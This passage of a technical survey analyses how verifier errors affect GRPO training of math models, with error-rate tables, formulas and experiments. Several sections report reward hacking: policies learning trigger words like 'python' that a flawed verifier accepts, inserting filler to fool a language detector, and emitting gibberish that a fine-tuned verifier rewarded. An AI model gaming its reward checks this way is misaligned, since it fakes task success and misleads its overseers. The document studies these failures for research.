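The gap is still sizable. If Math-Verify accepted no wrong answers, its scores would mean that it recognized about 71% of the correct numerical answers and 51% of the correct expressions. The datasets behind the 93% figure contain short answers, mostly chosen because a program can check them easily, while Yan and colleagues' set has complex numbers, matrices, intervals and answers with several values.

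GPT-4o also did worse on some answer types in this set, scoring 87.1% on answers with several values and 78.1% on equations. Yan and colleagues found that language models often reject a list because its values are in a different order from the reference, even when order doesn't matter. The models also reject unsimplified expressions because they look different from the reference, instead of simplifying them first.

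The ranking reverses on Yan and colleagues' hard split, where Math-Verify scores 76.0% and GPT-4o scores 72.6%. To build the split, they had five strong language models grade about 1.45 million responses and kept the cases where the models split three to two. People then labeled a sample, which left 1,000 responses. Of these, 709 are wrong, because larger models tended to err by accepting wrong answers. GPT-4o's score is therefore less than two points above the 70.9% that a program would get by rejecting every response.

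The hard split is very weak evidence about whether rules beat language models on difficult answers, because it contains only answers on which language models disagreed. When the five models divide three to two, at most three can be right, so their average score cannot exceed 60%, apart from variation between runs. Yan and colleagues measured an average of 60.6% for these models on the finished set. GPT-4o was not one of the five, but it probably shares many of their weaknesses. Math-Verify played no part in the selection, and it has an advantage on any set in which most answers are wrong.

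Models that reason before they answer did much better. GPT-OSS-120B scored 87.9%, and CompassVerifier-32B matched it.

### Trained verifiers that reject too much

In Li and colleagues' test, General-Verifier mostly errs by accepting wrong answers, and xVerify mostly errs by rejecting correct ones. The test contains university-level and competition questions in four sciences, with responses from the reasoning model QwQ-32B and labels from people with training in the subject. Li and colleagues report accuracy and recall. Their percentages for mathematics fit a set of 999 responses, 362 of them correct, and those counts are enough to work out both error rates. These are the results when the verifiers read the whole response and could write up to about 4,000 tokens:

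| Verifier | Accuracy | False negative rate, ρ⁻ | False positive rate, ρ⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-3B | 81.2% | 43% | 5% |
| xVerify-8B | 81.6% | 44% | 4% |
| General-Verifier | 68.8% | 12% | 42% |
| Huang and colleagues' own, 1.5B | 76.2% | 19% | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 85.4% | 20% | 12% |

The last column is an upper limit, because some errors may be cases where the verifier gave no usable verdict. Even so, the two families make opposite kinds of errors. xVerify behaves much like a strict rule-based checker here. It accepts few wrong answers but rejects more than 40% of correct ones. The most accurate verifier in the table is a general model not trained for the task.

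General-Verifier's 42% is far above the roughly 2% implied by Huang and colleagues' figures. One reason may be that Li and colleagues gave every model the prompt written for xVerify, and trained verifiers perform poorly with unfamiliar prompts. When Liu and colleagues ran xVerify with the prompt from Yan and colleagues' benchmark, it failed to follow the instructions at all. The responses were also long and difficult, and a small model may be more likely to accept a wrong answer when it comes with a long argument than when it is just a number.

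Li and colleagues also report a change in recall that seems at least as likely to be a mix-up in the figures as a real effect. When they raised the output limit for Qwen2.5-7B from 8 tokens to about 4,000, its accuracy in mathematics stayed at 78% while its recall dropped from 92% to 48%. If the drop is real, the model went from accepting too many answers to rejecting too many. But this model gives only a verdict under either limit, so the higher limit should make little difference. In chemistry and physics, its accuracy was identical to the second decimal place in both settings, while its recall moved by more than 11 points. The recall of the two xVerify models in the table did not change with the limit.

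VerifierBench gives separate evidence that learned verifiers can be too strict. On its math questions, GPT-4o scored 63.9%, xVerify-8B 64.3% and CompassVerifier-32B 84.1%. Liu and colleagues also report F1, an average of precision and recall that falls sharply when either is low, of 34.9% for GPT-4o and 80.8% for CompassVerifier-32B. Accuracy and F1 together determine how many correct answers each model accepted, about 10 per 100 test items for GPT-4o and 33 for CompassVerifier-32B. So at least 33 in 100 items were correct, and GPT-4o accepted at most three in ten of those. At least about two-thirds of its errors were false negatives.

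Verifiers make most of their errors on certain kinds of answer. On answers that are sequences, no other verifier of similar size reached an F1 of 40%, probably because the verifier has to compare them element by element and a single mistake makes the verdict wrong. Formulas and questions with several parts were also hard. A verifier can also correctly identify two answers as equivalent and still give the wrong verdict. If the problem says to simplify an expression, an equivalent unsimplified answer is wrong. If the reference lists several acceptable answers, a response that gives any one of them is right, but a verifier may mark it wrong for not giving them all.

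Annotators marked about 7% of the responses in VerifierBench as invalid, for example because the text breaks off or repeats itself. General models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, did noticeably worse on these than on ordinary right and wrong answers. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy could exploit this weakness, and they added a script to detect repeated text when they filtered their data.

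### What a single accuracy figure leaves out

The same verifiers look very different depending on how researchers chose the answers:

| Test set | How answers got in | Rejecting everything | Math-Verify | GPT-4o | xVerify-8B | CompassVerifier-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, main set | One right and one wrong per question | 50% | 67% | 93% | 92% | 93% |
| Yan and colleagues, hard split | Five models split three to two | 71% | 76% | 73% | 83% | 88% |
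| VerifierBench, math | Weaker models disagreed, then DeepSeek-V3 disagreed with itself | about 60% | not reported | 64% | 64% | 84% |
| *Reasoning over mathematical objects* | o3 and Math-Verify disagreed | 55% | 6% | not tested | not tested | 92% |

Math-Verify's 6% in the last row is misleading because the test included only answers on which it and o3 disagreed. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* took 100 answers that only Math-Verify had accepted and 100 that only o3 had accepted. Two people labeled each answer, and the researchers dropped those on which the pair disagreed or was unsure, leaving 168. Exactly one verifier was right on each answer, so their accuracies must add up to 100%. o3 scored 94% and Math-Verify scored 6%. These scores mean that o3 is usually right when the two differ, but they don't show how often that happens.

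Math-Verify had accepted 93 of the 168 answers in the set, and 88 of those were wrong. The answers were equations, matrices, piecewise functions and similar objects. A parser can apparently match part of such an answer and miss the rest. The high precision that Huang and colleagues measured on short answers may not extend to these, although a set built only from disagreements can't be used to estimate how common such false positives are.

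This test also reversed Huang and colleagues' ranking, with general models agreeing with the human labels more often than trained verifiers did. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, agreed on 92.3% of the answers and GPT-OSS-120B on 95.2%, compared with 82.7% for General-Verifier and 81.6% for CompassVerifier-3B, which are both trained verifiers. General-Verifier accepted 14 wrong answers and rejected 5 correct ones, while CompassVerifier-3B accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 26 of the 75 correct ones. The general models here are newer than the ones Huang and colleagues tested and reason better, which probably explains most of the reversal. They all date from 2025, so the stronger models of late 2026 would presumably be even better judges.

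Verifiers also tend to do best on tests made by their own developers. Every size of xVerify scored above 95% on the set its developers built. CompassVerifier leads VerifierBench by a wide margin, but its training data came from the same pipeline and catalog of errors as the benchmark. Liu and colleagues also had every model on VerifierBench answer without reasoning first, which disadvantages general models that rely on reasoning. On sets that other groups built, CompassVerifier's largest version ties with or trails GPT-OSS-120B.

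Even a more careful test would share one limitation with all of these, because their answers came from models that were not being trained on the verifier's verdicts. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts one odd kind of response that makes up a thousandth of a test set. The test would show an error of 0.1%. In training, if that response is the only one of 16 rollouts to earn a reward, it gets an advantage of +3.87, and the policy will write more like it. Huang and colleagues' trained verifier had better precision and recall on the fixed test than the untrained model they made it from. But the policy later learned to fool the trained verifier, and they saw no sign of this with the untrained one.

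## How checking errors change what the policy learns

A verifier's errors affect the policy only through the advantages that GRPO computes from its verdicts. If the errors are random, the policy should still move toward correct answers, but more slowly, as long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. However, most errors in real verifiers follow a pattern, such as always rejecting a certain answer format, and the policy can learn to avoid or produce that pattern. Training can then slow down, stall early or destroy the policy's ability to solve math problems.

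### How much of the signal survives

Let t stand for the truth about a rollout, 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The verifier rewards a wrong rollout with probability ρ⁺ and a correct one with probability 1 − ρ⁻. One formula for the average reward covers both cases:

$$E[r \mid t] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,t$$

The expression equals ρ⁺ when t is 0 and 1 − ρ⁻ when t is 1. The factor in brackets, J, is Youden's index, the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that ignores the answer has a J of 0.

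The ρ⁺ at the front is a reward for nothing, but it does no harm by itself, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. If a share p of the group's rollouts is correct, the mean reward is on average ρ⁺ + Jp, so the difference is

$$E[r - \text{mean} \mid t] = (\rho^+ + Jt) - (\rho^+ + Jp) = J(t - p)$$

A perfect verifier would give each rollout an advantage of t − p. The imperfect one gives J(t − p), so the advantage has the correct sign on average as long as J is positive.

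*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and Liu, 2025) treats the verifier as a noisy channel of this kind, with a separate rate for each type of error. The 10.4% false negative rate mentioned earlier comes from the paper's test of a rule-based checker on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Gupta and Joshi report that this checker accepted no wrong answers, so its J was about 0.90. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50.

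Suppose a policy gets a hard problem right in 5% of its rollouts. Out of 1,000 rollouts, the language-model verifier would accept 42 of the 50 correct ones and 319 of the 950 wrong ones, so only about 12% of its rewards would go to correct answers. The update would still point the right way on average, because its direction depends on J, the difference between the acceptance rates for correct rollouts (84%) and wrong ones (34%).

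GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, and errors change that too. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the update shrinks to this fraction of its clean size:

$$J \times \frac{\sigma}{\tilde{\sigma}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and σ̃ that of the verdicts. Putting Cai and colleagues' rates into the formula gives the share of the clean update that survives:

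| Share of rollouts that are correct | Rule-based checker | Language-model verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | 23% |
| 50% | 90% | 51% |
| 95% | 55% | 28% |

On a hard problem, nearly all the true rewards are 0, but the language-model verifier's false positives turn the verdicts into a mixture of 0s and 1s. This more than doubles the standard deviation, and because GRPO divides by it, correct answers get a smaller advantage. False negatives also raise the standard deviation on easy problems, where nearly all the true rewards are 1. A strict checker therefore does little harm on hard problems, where the policy has the most to learn, as long as it rejects correct answers at random.

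### Eight rollouts, two of them correct

The formulas describe averages. In a single group, the errors are easier to see. Suppose that the policy writes eight rollouts for one problem and two of them are correct. The advantages depend on the verifier as follows:

| What the verifier does | Correct rollouts | Wrong rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | +1.73 each | −0.58 each |
| Rejects one correct answer | +2.65 and −0.38 | −0.38 each |
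| Accepts one wrong answer | +1.29 each | +1.29 for one, −0.77 for the other five |
| Rejects both correct answers | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects both correct answers and accepts one wrong one | −0.38 each | +2.65 for one, −0.38 for the other five |

If two of eight rollouts are correct and the verifier rejects one of them, GRPO treats it exactly like the six wrong ones and reinforces the other correct rollout more strongly than it would with a perfect verifier. The policy still learns to solve the problem, but it learns to write the solution the way the accepted rollout did. If the verifier instead accepts a wrong answer, GRPO reinforces it as strongly as a correct one.

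If the verifier rejects both correct answers, all the verdicts and advantages are 0, so the policy learns nothing from having solved the problem twice. GRPO's penalty for drifting from an earlier model can still move the weights a little. At the rule-based checker's 10.4% error rate, with independent errors, this would happen in about 1% of groups with two correct and six wrong answers. The language-model verifier errs far more often and would accept at least one of the six wrong answers in about 91% of these groups.

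### When the errors are random

An error is random if, once the truth about a rollout is known, nothing else about the problem or the response makes it more likely. The policy can do nothing about such errors, so ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ stay the same throughout training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens over a whole training run under this assumption. They average away the luck of sampling and sort the responses to a problem into a few recurring solution paths, some right and some wrong. In the simplest case, with one right path and one wrong one, the share of correct rollouts changes at the rate

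$$\frac{dp}{d\tau} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde{\sigma}}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and τ is training time. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J settles the direction. If J is above zero, the policy ends up always right. If it is below zero, the policy ends up always wrong, and at exactly zero it drifts. The factor p²(1 − p)² vanishes when p is 0 or 1, so a problem that the policy never solves stays unsolved whatever the verifier does.

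According to this analysis, noise changes how fast a policy learns but not its final accuracy. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 requires about twice as many training steps. Their equation implies a larger slowdown on hard problems, because σ̃ also grows. For the language-model verifier above, early training on a problem with 5% correct rollouts would take more than four times as long. False negatives also slow the end of training, because they make the remaining error eventually fall in inverse proportion to the number of steps instead of the square of that number.

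Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python programming, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and random errors injected at chosen rates. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, but the noisy runs did not catch up with the clean run within the training time. For a J of 0.3, Gupta and Joshi quote scores of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for the clean run.

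More training may not close such a gap. GRPO's penalty for drifting pulls the policy back toward an earlier model, and training settles where this pull balances the push from the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that because noise weakens only the push, training settles at a lower accuracy, however long it runs. In their experiments, a verifier that accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of correct ones lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH from 52.2% to 39.5%, while Llama-3.2-3B lost less than 2 points. With rates of 30% and 40%, the Qwen model fell to 24.9% and the Llama model barely changed. J is the same for both models, so it can't explain the difference. Gupta and Joshi also point out that these runs left out GRPO's usual cap on the size of an update, and that a short test with the cap restored recovered about 6 points.

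*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction on grade-school word problems with two small Qwen models and found that the accuracy gap persisted even with many more rollouts per problem. This seems to conflict with the claim that compute can make up for noise, but it doesn't directly test Rad and colleagues' argument, which is about extra training steps. Extra rollouts mostly reduce random variation from sampling and don't change J.

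The most optimistic result comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which reduced J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on math problems, compared with 75% with clean rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that the model learned nothing at 50%, where J is zero, as the theory predicts. They also report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

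A second experiment in the same paper suggests why the Qwen model did so well. Lv and colleagues rewarded responses only for containing phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking the answers, and the model still scored above 70%. Much of the climb from 5% probably came from bringing out an ability the model already had, which doesn't require an accurate verifier. The 3-point gap between the clean and noisy runs may be better evidence of how much noise hurts training than the 67-point improvement is of robustness to noise.

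### When the errors follow a pattern

A systematic error depends on some feature of the problem or the response, such as a format, a keyword or the size of the answer. Its rate changes during training because the policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature. Egashira and colleagues added such errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, so they could track the oracle reward throughout training. They trained for up to 500 steps, each with 64 new problems and 4 rollouts per problem, then tested the policies on 500 fresh problems. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B scored 20.6% and OLMo3-7B scored 16.2%.

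| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects responses that use a common LaTeX marker for formulas | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the reference | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
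| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the imperfect runs into three outcomes. In a delay, the policy learns more slowly but ends near the clean run, as happened with random errors and the rejected marker. This description fits OLMo's 80.0% only loosely, since that is 13 points below its clean run. In a plateau, the oracle reward rises but stops improving early. The 10% tolerance caused a plateau because near misses are easy to produce. By about step 50, the verifier accepted almost every wrong answer, so the rollouts in each group all earned the same reward and the updates carried almost no information.

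In a collapse, the oracle reward falls. Both "python" and "certainly" eventually earned a reward every time, but "python" did more damage. The policy that earned rewards for it learned to write Python code, which it could not run, and then made up the output. This replaced the reasoning that produced correct answers. With "certainly", the policy put the word at the start of an ordinary solution and still did the arithmetic.

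The pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. Some systematic errors were hard to exploit. When the verifier accepted any response whose length fell within a certain range, the policy mostly failed to hit that range on purpose, and the error only delayed training.

### Why the starting error rate predicts so little

To explain when a trigger leads to a plateau and when to a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define its conditional advantage. They take all the responses that contain the trigger, compute the advantage each would have under the perfect verifier, and average these:

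$$C = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} A_i^*$$

S is the set of responses with the trigger, and A* is the advantage computed from true rewards. In the group of eight above, a phrase that appears in one correct and one wrong rollout has a conditional advantage of (1.73 − 0.58)/2, or about +0.58, while a phrase that appears only in wrong rollouts has one of −0.58. The conditional advantage measures whether the behavior that accompanies the phrase tends to occur with correct answers.

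The researchers then ran about 60 training runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the range of results:

| Phrase that earns a reward | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
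| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

The top two phrases were about equally common, so the verifier's false positive rate was similar for both when training began. One policy learned to write "add X to the result" at each step and kept most of its skill. The other learned to repeat the prompt, which contains "reason step by", over and over without answering. "Let me verify" was slightly more correlated with wrong answers than "reason step by", but it was rarer, and the policy learned to solve the problems without it. A phrase that starts out rare can still spread if it is correlated with correct answers, as "add the first" did.

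Accepting a strictly smaller set of wrong answers can do more damage. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, so that only those above the reference answer passed, or only those below it. The initial false positive rate was lower than with the full range, but the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo. The full range allows errors in both directions, while half of it rewards a policy for always overestimating or always underestimating.

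The effect of a checking error also depends on what the policy tends to write. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 never wrote "python" during training, so the planted error never occurred and the run matched one without it. Measuring how often the flaw caused errors on that model's outputs would have given a rate of zero, even though the same flaw ruined two other models.

Rule-based checkers contain errors of this kind too, such as the numeric tolerance in *Where the Verifier Fails* that accepts off-by-one answers when the reference is large. Egashira and colleagues tried the same tolerance, one part in ten thousand, on the instruction-following model. Training plateaued, and wider tolerances made it collapse. The effect is probably much weaker on ordinary math problems with small whole-number answers, because near misses are more likely in long decimal sums.

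Two further experiments show that the exploitation can be fragile. When "python" earned a reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the word. A trigger that often fails is less useful to a policy that can also earn rewards by solving the problem. In the other experiment, using the perfect verifier on every tenth step turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger while also learning to solve the problem.

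### Policies that learn around a rejection

Systematic false negatives were much less harmful, because a policy can often learn to avoid them. In the most extreme case Egashira and colleagues tried, the verifier rejected every response detected as English. It rejected almost all correct answers at first, but the few it accepted were enough for the policies to learn to avoid rejection within the run. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo kept using English and learned to insert repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its responses. Both then learned arithmetic, but later than in a clean run.

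A policy can satisfy a real checker in the same way, for example by dropping the full stop after a boxed answer or writing 1/2 in the one form the checker can read. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to append a box because Math-Verify looks for one. Adapting to the checker takes some training time and narrows the policy's style. It may also explain why rule-based checkers that reject a tenth of correct answers have still trained strong models.

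A policy can escape false rejections only if the checker accepts some form of the correct answer and some rollouts produce that form early in training. If a checker cannot read sets, no change of style helps a policy whose correct answer is a set. Egashira and colleagues note that when a verifier rejects every answer from some domain, the policy can at best plateau there. For such problems, ρ⁻, the rate at which correct answers are rejected, is 1, and any group whose answers are all rejected, including the correct ones, gets an update of zero.

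When a policy changes its behavior to avoid false negatives, it can also change how often it triggers false positives. In one run, the verifier rejected English and accepted anything containing "Certainly". Qwen switched to Chinese and so rarely wrote "Certainly", and its training was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely under the same two rules.

### Wrong reference answers

A wrong reference answer causes a systematic error on that problem, which the policy cannot avoid by writing its answer differently. For the earlier coin problem, stored with the wrong answer 1/4, J is negative.

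Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured the damage from wrong references. They began with a dataset that an earlier group had built from a model's wrong answers to test training on 100% wrong references. That group had found that such training barely hurt. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong references and found that 8 were correct. They had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, removed references that matched any of them, and had GPT-5 search for matches in unusual formats. This excluded the 16.4% mentioned earlier and left 12,769 problems with wrong references.

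Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong reference answers lowered its score by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on another competition set, compared with training on correct ones. The model did no better than one rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. During training, it collected about two and a half times as much reward as the model with correct references, because the wrong references were mistakes that the untrained model already tended to make.

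Using random numbers between 1 and 1,000 as reference answers did even more harm, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. Almost no responses match a random number, so J is close to zero and Rad and colleagues' equation predicts very little change. The model may have got worse because GRPO gives the largest advantage to a response that is the only one in its group marked correct. With 16 rollouts per problem, a single response that happened to match the random number got an advantage of +3.87, which made the kind of guessing that produced it more likely.

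Zhu and Kang say their results refute the claim that this kind of training tolerates noise, and they object that Lv and colleagues' random flips do not resemble the errors of a deterministic checker. Gupta and Joshi see little conflict, since the two papers studied different errors. The measured losses are also closer than the titles suggest. Lv and colleagues lost almost 4 points on MATH-500 when they flipped 40% of the questions. Zhu and Kang lost more than 3 points on the same benchmark with 50% wrong references, and an average of 1.5 points across five benchmarks with 10%. The comparison is rough because the models and starting points differ, but the 9-point loss comes from a dataset with no correct references.

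Two kinds of checking error affect the policy differently even when they occur at the same rate. Flipping a question's rewards reinforces all wrong answers equally, so the policy learns no particular mistake, and questions with correct rewards can outweigh the error. A wrong reference taken from the model's own errors reinforces the same mistake each time. Zhu and Kang found that models trained with such references solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had several attempts. None of the five modified algorithms they tried recovered the lost performance, including a gradient correction given the true error rates.

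Human errors may be worse than synthetic ones. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 faulty items in a set of 600 database questions with human-written reference queries, and training on the corrected set raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. Nobody has done the same for a large set of math problems, which are probably less ambiguous than database questions.

### Errors that a whole group shares

Corrections based on J commonly assume that a verifier's errors are independent, which is doubtful within a GRPO group. All the rollouts answer the same question, so they tend to give the answer in the same form, and a checker that can't read that form will reject them all. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B to each of 24,998 math problems and graded them with four rule-based checkers. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53,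 where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together. By a standard formula from survey statistics, eight rollouts then give as much information about errors as about 1.7 independent ones (8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53)).

The correlation depended on the form of the answer. It was about zero for answers with units written as text, 0.09 for those with trailing whitespace, 0.47 for fractions, 0.66 for intervals and 0.69 for square roots. This fits the explanation that a policy adds a stray line break in only some of its eight rollouts, whereas an interval answer is an interval in all of them.

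The correlation of 0.53 probably overstates the problem. Xin points out that differences in question difficulty alone make results within a group alike. Also, Xin computed the correlation from the checkers' verdicts and the reference answers, without the human labels collected for another part of the study. Verdicts alone don't show whether a rejected answer was correct, so some of the "errors" may be wrong answers that the checker rightly rejected.

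The same doubt applies to the finding that about 65% of groups had unanimous verdicts and therefore zero advantages. If every rollout had the same 26% chance of success, only about 9% of groups would be unanimous. A perfect verifier would also produce many unanimous groups, because the policy always solves some problems and never solves others.

Correlation between errors does not by itself invalidate the formula J(t − p). Averages add the same way whether or not errors occur together, so the direction of the average update stays the same. Correlation mainly changes how often the verifier rejects every correct answer in a group. With two correct answers and a 10.4% false negative rate, the verifier rejects both about 1% of the time if the errors are independent and about 10% of the time if they always coincide.

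The formula no longer holds if the error rate varies from problem to problem. The same average error rate of 10.4% could mean that the checker rejects a tenth of the correct answers to every problem, which slows training slightly, or that it rejects every correct answer to a tenth of the problems, so the policy learns nothing from those problems.

Errors that affect a whole group can also do less damage than scattered ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on programming tasks in which flipping every verdict in up to 15% of groups kept the best score within 2 points of a clean run. Flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points, even though J was higher. This is probably because a unanimous group stays unanimous when flipped, so every advantage remains zero, whereas a single false positive among eight wrong answers gives that answer an advantage of +2.65.

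## The same policy trained with rules and with a learned verifier

Adding a learned verifier to a rule-based checker usually makes the trained policy slightly better at math. When researchers trained the same policy on the same problems and changed only the verifier, the learned one typically raised benchmark averages by 0.8 to 3.6 points. In some runs, however, policies trained with weak judges ended up worse than they started, and one policy's accuracy collapsed after it learned to fool its verifier.

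### The hybrid verifier and its error rates

Most of these runs use a hybrid verifier, which grades each response in up to three steps:

1. A rule-based checker compares the final answer with the reference answer.
2. If the checker accepts the answer, the response earns a reward of 1 and grading stops.
3. If the checker rejects it, a learned verifier compares the same two answers, and its verdict becomes the reward.

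In the coin problem, "one half" probably fails step 1 and earns its reward in step 3. The wrong answer 1/4 also fails step 1, so it is checked again and earns a reward if the learned verifier mistakenly accepts it.

The hybrid rejects a correct answer only if both of its parts do. If m is the share of rule-rejected correct answers that the learned verifier also rejects, then

$$\rho^-_{\text{hybrid}} = \rho^-_{\text{rule}} \times m$$

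A wrong answer earns a reward if either part accepts it. If a is the share of rule-rejected wrong answers that the learned verifier accepts, then

$$\rho^+_{\text{hybrid}} = \rho^+_{\text{rule}} + (1 - \rho^+_{\text{rule}}) \times a$$

Rule-based checkers accept almost no wrong answers, so the first term is close to zero and the hybrid's false positive rate is about a. Nearly every wrong answer reaches the learned verifier, so a is also close to that verifier's own false positive rate. Putting rules in front of a learned verifier therefore removes many of its false negatives but almost none of its false positives.

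The hybrid has a higher J than rules alone only if the share of correct answers it recovers is larger than the share of wrong answers it newly accepts. If the checker rejects 7% of correct answers, adding a learned verifier can raise J by at most 0.07, but a verifier that accepts many wrong answers can lower it by far more. On MATH-500, Cai and colleagues measured a checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers and a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, a hybrid of the two would reject only 1.7% of correct answers, but its J would be 0.65, compared with 0.90 for the checker alone.

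Small learned verifiers make far fewer false positives on short answers. Huang and colleagues ran several, alone and behind Math-Verify, on the responses of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Their precision and recall figures, averaged over the four math sets, give these error rates:

| Learned verifier | Correct answers rejected, alone | Correct answers rejected, hybrid | Wrong answers accepted per 100 correct, alone | Wrong answers accepted per 100 correct, hybrid |
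|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 1.5B model | 23.9% | 4.4% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 9.4% | 3.2% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| xVerify-3B | 4.8% | 1.9% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| General-Verifier, 1.5B | 2.9% | 1.2% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Math-Verify alone rejected 7.1% of correct answers and accepted 0.5 wrong answers per 100 correct ones. Each hybrid accepts about as many wrong answers as its learned verifier does alone, as the formulas predict.

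The two parts' errors are not independent, though. The untrained model rejected about a quarter of all correct answers, but about half of the correct answers that Math-Verify had already rejected. Huang and colleagues attribute some of the model's rejections to overthinking straightforward cases, which the rules handle.

### Four hybrids on one training set

Huang and colleagues then used these hybrids as rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, without instruction tuning, with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of math problems whose answers are mostly short and easy to check. Each step used 1,024 problems with 8 rollouts each, which gave the verifier 8,192 responses to grade. They switched off the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A run took about three days on 32 GPUs.

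The first column below shows the verifier that supplied the reward. The scores come from the best checkpoint (saved copy of the policy) of each run, and a rule-based program graded them:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.2 | 64.6 | 25.7 | 30.1 | 0.3 | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| Math-Verify alone | 92.8 | 80.0 | 37.5 | 42.2 | 15.3 | 62.3 | 55.0 |
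| Hybrid with untrained 1.5B model | 93.3 | 82.4 | 41.2 | 42.5 | 20.4 | 64.1 | 57.3 |
| Hybrid with fine-tuned 1.5B model | 93.0 | 79.8 | 40.4 | 40.1 | 17.8 | 62.2 | 55.6 |
| Hybrid with General-Verifier | 92.5 | 82.0 | 43.0 | 40.9 | 18.4 | 65.2 | 57.0 |

Training with rules alone raised the average by 14.0 points, and adding the untrained model raised it by another 2.3. Most of the extra gain came from AIME, Minerva Math (university-level science problems) and MATH-500. Scores on grade-school problems and OlympiadBench barely changed.

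The hybrid made training take 25.7% longer. Huang and colleagues say that training longer with rules would not produce the same gain, because the gap stayed open as training went on. Training used no drift penalty, so the pull of such a penalty, which can make a gap permanent, can't be the cause. A more likely cause is that Math-Verify rejects every correct answer to some problems, so the policy never learns from them however long it trains.

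General-Verifier accepted 86% of the correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected, compared with 49% for the untrained model, yet the policy trained with it was 0.3 points weaker. A difference that small between single runs means little, but the extra recall clearly did not improve the policy by a similar amount.

On a science dataset where Math-Verify recognizes only 47% of correct answers, the hybrid's lead over rules grew to 3.6 points. This gap is small given how many correct answers Math-Verify misses, which fits the earlier finding that policies can learn to write answers in forms a checker accepts.

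### The run that collapsed

Fine-tuning improved the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on the fixed test but made it a worse reward in training. Around step 450 of the run with the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward jumped while the policy's real accuracy fell, and training collapsed. The policy had learned to give answers such as a single symbol or a string of gibberish, which the verifier accepted.

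Huang and colleagues detected this by tracking an oracle reward. At each saved checkpoint, the policy answered 1,000 sampled training problems and GPT-4o graded the answers. The oracle reward stayed close to the training reward in the other runs, but in the fine-tuned verifier's run it diverged from the training reward at the jump.

The table of scores shows none of this because it reports the best checkpoint, which came from before the collapse. The run averages 55.6 there, slightly better than rules alone. An earlier version of the paper gave the run an average of 58.1, close to the 58.3 it reported for the untrained verifier. The difference between 58.1 and 55.6 comes entirely from AMC 2023, a competition with 40 problems in this set. The policy scored 77.5% on it with one attempt per problem, but 62.2% in the revised version, which averages 32 attempts. The lucky score raised the run's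 average by 2.5 points, more than the untrained verifier's lead over rules.

Fine-tuning may not be the only reason this verifier failed, because Huang and colleagues also gave it a different prompt. The untrained model's prompt contained only the two answers and an instruction to reject anything nonsensical, such as a random string. The prompt for trained verifiers added the question but left out that instruction, which applies directly to gibberish. No run separates the effect of the prompt from that of fine-tuning.

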